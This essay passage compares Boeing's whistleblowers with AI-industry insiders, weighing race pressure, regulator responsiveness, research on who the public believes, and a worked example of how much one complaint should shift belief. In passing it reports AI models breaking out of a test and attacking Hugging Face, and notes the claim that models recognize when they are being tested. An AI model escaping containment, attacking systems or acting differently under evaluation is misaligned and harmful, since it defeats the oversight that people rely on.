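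Insiders in both industries describe similar race pressure, in which managers choose a date and the safety work has to fit into the time left. Saunders said this about OpenAI's launches, and the single week of testing for GPT-4o fits his description. O'Neill makes the same allegation about Wisk's first flight. Her case belongs to both fields, since OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing* (2026) counts software that flies an aircraft without a pilot as an AI system.

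Boeing's history allows a rough comparison of its decisions before and after Airbus launched the A320neo. In the 2000s the company wavered between improving the 737 and designing a new, smaller aircraft. It was in no great hurry to decide because the existing 737 was still in demand, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. About nine months after the A320neo launch, Boeing had committed to the 737 MAX, and its managers were soon reviewing the program beside countdown clocks.

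The AI witnesses at the Senate hearing of September 2024 explained why a company might find it hard to slow down alone. David Evan Harris, a former Facebook employee, said that in 2018 the company tried to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the viral videos instead, and Facebook later had to work to win back its users. Harris also described a joke he knew from at least two of the biggest technology companies that compares regulators to a bear chasing a group of people. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only has to stay ahead of one other. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said she had heard people at several companies say "please help us slow down", according to Hendrix's transcript.

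At Google, Margaret Mitchell had trouble interesting colleagues in the foreseeable harms of their models because the company rewarded launches. She and others therefore invented the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A team could launch a model card like any other product.

A company can also overestimate the pressure from its competitors. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. Toner made a similar point about China in 2024, saying that Chinese developers were struggling to keep up and that their government already regulated them quite heavily.

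Companies without a serious competitor also have deadlines. When Boeing managers refused to pause the 737 line in 2018, they cited suppliers, airlines and the stock price. Boeing had already won the orders for those planes, so it was under more pressure to keep its promises than to beat Airbus. Most of the workers who spoke to the NTSB saw deadlines as normal.

The evidence is therefore strong for launches and new designs, and weaker for daily work in a factory. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o a day before a Google event is probably the clearest example, because the date is hard to explain without the competitor. At Boeing, the race also did harm unrelated to timing, because the goal of avoiding simulator training gave the company a reason to reject safety features.

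### Do authorities wait for an accident?

The FAA limited 737 MAX production after a door plug blew out, not after Pierson's letters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after their models had entered other organizations' systems. The pauses came before Coxon resigned. The week he resigned, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety before it was too late.

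Other industries were also regulated only after disasters. *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, a newsletter from the company Forum AI, traces modern building codes to events such as the Great Chicago Fire of 1871 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 workers. Until then, builders had largely certified their own work.

Authorities do sometimes act on a warning. The FAA confirmed part of Barnett's complaint within two months, and in May 2024 it investigated skipped 787 inspections after an employee spotted the problem and Boeing reported it. Boeing also largely stopped delivering 787s for almost two years over the fuselage gaps, although none of the aircraft had crashed and the problem had not yet hurt anyone. The halt was very expensive, and it began with Boeing's own discovery rather than with a whistleblower.

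An overloaded regulator would produce much of this pattern even if it took every warning seriously. A hole in the side of an aircraft is obviously a real problem, whereas a tip may take months to confirm. The type of claim matters too, because it is easier to search for missing parts than to establish why a manager blocked a transfer. According to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, the FAA took two months to look into Barnett's report of missing parts, but OSHA took almost four years to decide whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

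Wilson and colleagues suggest another reason why warnings fail, which is that the Boeing whistleblowers did not know about one another, so the company could dismiss each complaint separately. If they had come forward together, a regulator might have seen a pattern. This seems right for Barnett and Mohawk, who described similar problems with lost parts at factories on opposite sides of the country. It is less convincing for Salehpour, because checking his complaint about gaps required an engineering test more than another witness.

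Successful warnings are also easy to miss. If an inspector's complaint gets a bad part replaced, the aircraft lands normally and no newspaper reports it. Mitchell and Harris found that safety staff at technology companies struggle to win promotion for the same reason. Any list of famous cases will therefore make authorities look less responsive than they are.

Authorities seem willing to act on a warning they can easily check, but they have usually needed an incident before imposing restrictions that cost a company a lot of money. Whether this holds for AI could barely be tested in 2024, because no federal agency had the power to stop a release. Saunders told the senators that waiting for an incident could hurt the industry as well as the public, since countries cut back on nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster.

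### Blumenthal's two groups of witnesses

Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced both the Boeing and the AI witnesses as people who knew what had happened because they had been there. In April 2024, in *Examining Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*, he promised "personal, eyewitness, factual stories" about the company (Blumenthal, 2024). In September he told the AI witnesses that they "saw firsthand" how their employers had dealt with safety.

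In the Boeing statement, he kept mostly to what people said they had seen. He put into the record two letters from people who had contacted his staff in the days before the hearing. In one, a South Carolina mechanic wrote that when workers objected to breaking procedures, they were told that hundreds of people outside the gate wanted their jobs.

Early in the AI hearing, Blumenthal said that AI as smart as a person might be only one to three years away. He asked the witnesses for their own forecasts only in the last few minutes and told them they didn't have to give any. Saunders estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. Mitchell did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. Harris thought the date might not matter much, because licensing and liability rules would help with both present and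 future harms. Blumenthal agreed that Congress should act on the abuses it could already see.

Saunders and Mitchell had both worked inside leading AI companies, yet they disagreed about whether the question made sense. Their experience made them good witnesses to how a company handles a launch, but it helped them less in predicting what would happen in 2027.

Eyewitness evidence can also seem to prove more than it does. Blumenthal said that the gaps Salehpour described between badly joined fuselage sections were "the kind of concerns that led to" the door plug blowout. The plug came off because four bolts were missing, and the gaps did not contribute.

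### Research on who people believe

People do seem to see insiders as more legitimate critics. Ninova-Solovykh, Wahl and Einwiller (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, asked Americans to imagine a protest against an invented retailer's climate policy. Participants read about either employees or activists, who used either peaceful or aggressive language. In the 279 responses analyzed, participants considered employees more legitimate than activists. They rated aggressive activists lowest, but aggressive language did not hurt employees in the same way.

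This may help explain why Coxon could accuse two companies of "gambling with our lives" and still get a sympathetic hearing. But the researchers measured legitimacy by asking whether people supported the protest and thought it appropriate, not whether they believed what the protesters said. Ninova-Solovykh and colleagues also distinguish employee protests from whistleblowing, which usually involves one person reporting wrongdoing.

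Whistleblowers are probably more likely to be believed if they give their names. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) found in an experiment that investigators considered anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones. This is unfortunate for workers who hide their names because they have the most to lose, such as the four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously.

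People's politics may also affect whether they trust a whistleblower. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* reports preliminary results from an experiment with a single news story. Conservatives trusted a whistleblower more than an official source, while liberals trusted the official source more.

The best evidence on whether forecasts persuade people comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI. In July, the researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the attack,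 and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

The groups were small and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so it's hard to say how much of the effect came from the incident. The July message also relied on chief executives, whom people may distrust for reasons that don't apply to a researcher who has just quit. The result does fit an explanation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. An actual attack on a company is easier for them to picture.

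Forecasts can still reach a large audience. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The poll came after both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so it can't separate the effect of the incident from that of the warning. Lichtenberg points out that Geoffrey Hinton, who is far more famous than Coxon, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent after leaving Google in 2023, but his warning had much less political effect.

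Some of the doubt about forecasts is a reasonable response to thin evidence. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that AI's harms over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", and that the larger fears could not yet be tested. By September 2026, this was no longer true of the fear that models would escape from tests.

People therefore seem to find a concrete event more persuasive than a prediction, and to listen more to employees than to outsiders. But none of these studies compared an insider's eyewitness account with a forecast by the same insider, so it is plausible but unproven that listeners trust the eyewitness account more. Researchers could test this fairly inexpensively by showing people two versions of a resignation letter, one describing what the writer saw and the other predicting what will happen.

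### How much one complaint should change your mind

The FAA finds a violation in fewer than one in ten of the safety complaints it receives. A new complaint can still deserve close attention even if it is probably wrong, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

If 10 of 100 factories are losing defective parts, then before anyone complains, the chance that any given factory has the problem is 10 percent.

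1. Workers complain at five of the 10 bad factories. At the others, nobody notices or everyone is afraid.
2. Workers also complain at 18 of the 90 good factories, because of misunderstandings or grudges.
3. The regulator receives 23 complaints. Five of them are right, or about 22 percent.
4. Investigators confirm two of the five and miss the other three. They never confirm a false complaint.

In this example, the regulator upholds two of 23 complaints, or 8.7 percent, very close to the FAA's real figure. Most of the complaints are wrong, but a complaint still raises the chance that a factory is losing parts from 10 percent to 22 percent. If an investigation costs $1 million and always reveals the problem, a complaint justifies one whenever missing the problem would cost more than about $4.6 million.

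A closed case also offers only limited reassurance. Of the 21 complaints the regulator rejects, three are right, so a given factory in that group has a 14 percent chance of having the problem, which is still higher than before anyone complained.

A second complaint would add a lot. Workers complain at 50 percent of bad factories and 20 percent of good ones, so a complaint is 2.5 times as likely when the problem is real. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. To use it, we multiply the odds by 2.5 for each independent complaint:

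- No complaint: odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent
- One complaint: odds of 2.5 to 9, or 22 percent
- Two complaints: odds of 6.25 to 9, or 41 percent

The second worker needs to have noticed the problem independently. Someone who complains after reading about the first complaint in a newspaper adds much less evidence.

How much a complaint should raise concern depends heavily on how many real problems FAA investigators miss, which nobody knows. If they had caught every one, an 8.7 percent success rate would mean that only two of the 23 complaints were right, and a complaint would be no reason to worry more than before.

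The same method gives a much smaller result for a forecast of catastrophe. Researchers who already fear AI might issue warnings whether or not a disaster is coming. Suppose a researcher has a 60 percent chance of warning the public if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a warning would raise a 10 percent estimate to just under 12 percent. A thousand signatures would add less than a thousand independent warnings, because the signatories mostly rely on the same evidence.

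A researcher's claim deserves more weight when it is specific. Coxon's remark that models recognize when someone is testing them should persuade an outsider more than his prediction about the end of the decade, because other researchers can check it by running the tests themselves.

### Using Boeing to argue about AI

In July 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared the two industries in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*. The group argued that executives can sincerely care about safety and still take a shortcut when a launch date is near, and that a shortcut they meant to take once can become a habit. It quoted Leike's complaint about "shiny products" as a sign that this was happening at OpenAI.

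The article gets two details wrong. Boeing had agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but the court never accepted the plea, and MCAS was not an autopilot. Neither mistake does much to weaken an argument about incentives.

Forum AI cites Boeing in criticizing AI companies that assess their own models, saying the 737 MAX showed what happens when manufacturers "effectively certify their own products". This oversimplifies delegated certification, since the FAA itself issued the 737 MAX's type certificate and approved the aircraft that later lost its door plug. Outside inspectors help only if they have the right information and look in the right place, and the same limits apply to anyone auditing an AI lab.

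Wilson and colleagues compare the two more carefully, drawing lessons from aviation for an AI whistleblower law without claiming that aviation shows AI to be dangerous. They would copy the right to refuse work that seems to break safety rules, and avoid the long delays that Barnett went through. Both lessons are sensible whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

The most serious objection to the analogy is that AI has far fewer rules and inspectable parts than aviation, and a much shorter record of accidents. An engineer can measure a misdrilled hole and estimate how it will affect the fuselage. Mitchell told the Senate that AI developers have no comparable science connecting the data they put into a model to what comes out, and compared them to a baker who doesn't know what the ingredients do to the cake.

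The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that AI safety, unlike aviation, "is not legislated", but saw this as a reason to worry more. If Boeing could neglect quality despite having a regulator, a company without one might do worse. This is a reasonable argument about how companies behave, but we can't infer from it how dangerous their products are, since a careless company can make a harmless product.

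The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that aviation companies voluntarily invest in testing, more than research labs do, and that the industry is unusually open about its mistakes. Boeing may therefore not be typical even of its own industry. Or its case may show that if race pressure can damage safety in such a careful industry, it can do so anywhere. The second reading is more worrying, but one company is not enough evidence to choose between them. Airbus was in the same race, so a fair test would look at how it treated its employees' warnings.

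People have also used aviation to make the opposite argument. Shortly after the second 737 MAX crash, Quartz reported that experts regarded air travel as the gold standard for autonomous safety, and that supporters of self-driving cars could no longer rely on the comparison in the same way. Because people can cite aviation as either a reassurance or a warning, it doesn't settle much about a different technology.

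Boeing's record should make it somewhat easier to believe an AI worker who says that managers cut a test short, ignored a report or punished someone for complaining. It gives almost no support to a prediction that a future model will escape human control. The Hugging Face attack is far better evidence for that, because it involved an AI model. Nobody seems to have measured whether the Boeing scandals made the public more willing to believe AI researchers.

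Insiders are more important in AI than in aviation. A badly built aircraft usually can't hurt passengers until it leaves the factory. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that some catastrophic AI risks could appear long before a company releases a model, while only its own staff are using it. Those employees might be the only people in a position to notice. They would also work for the executives most worried about leaks, and outsiders would not have the kind of evidence that wreckage provides after a plane crash.
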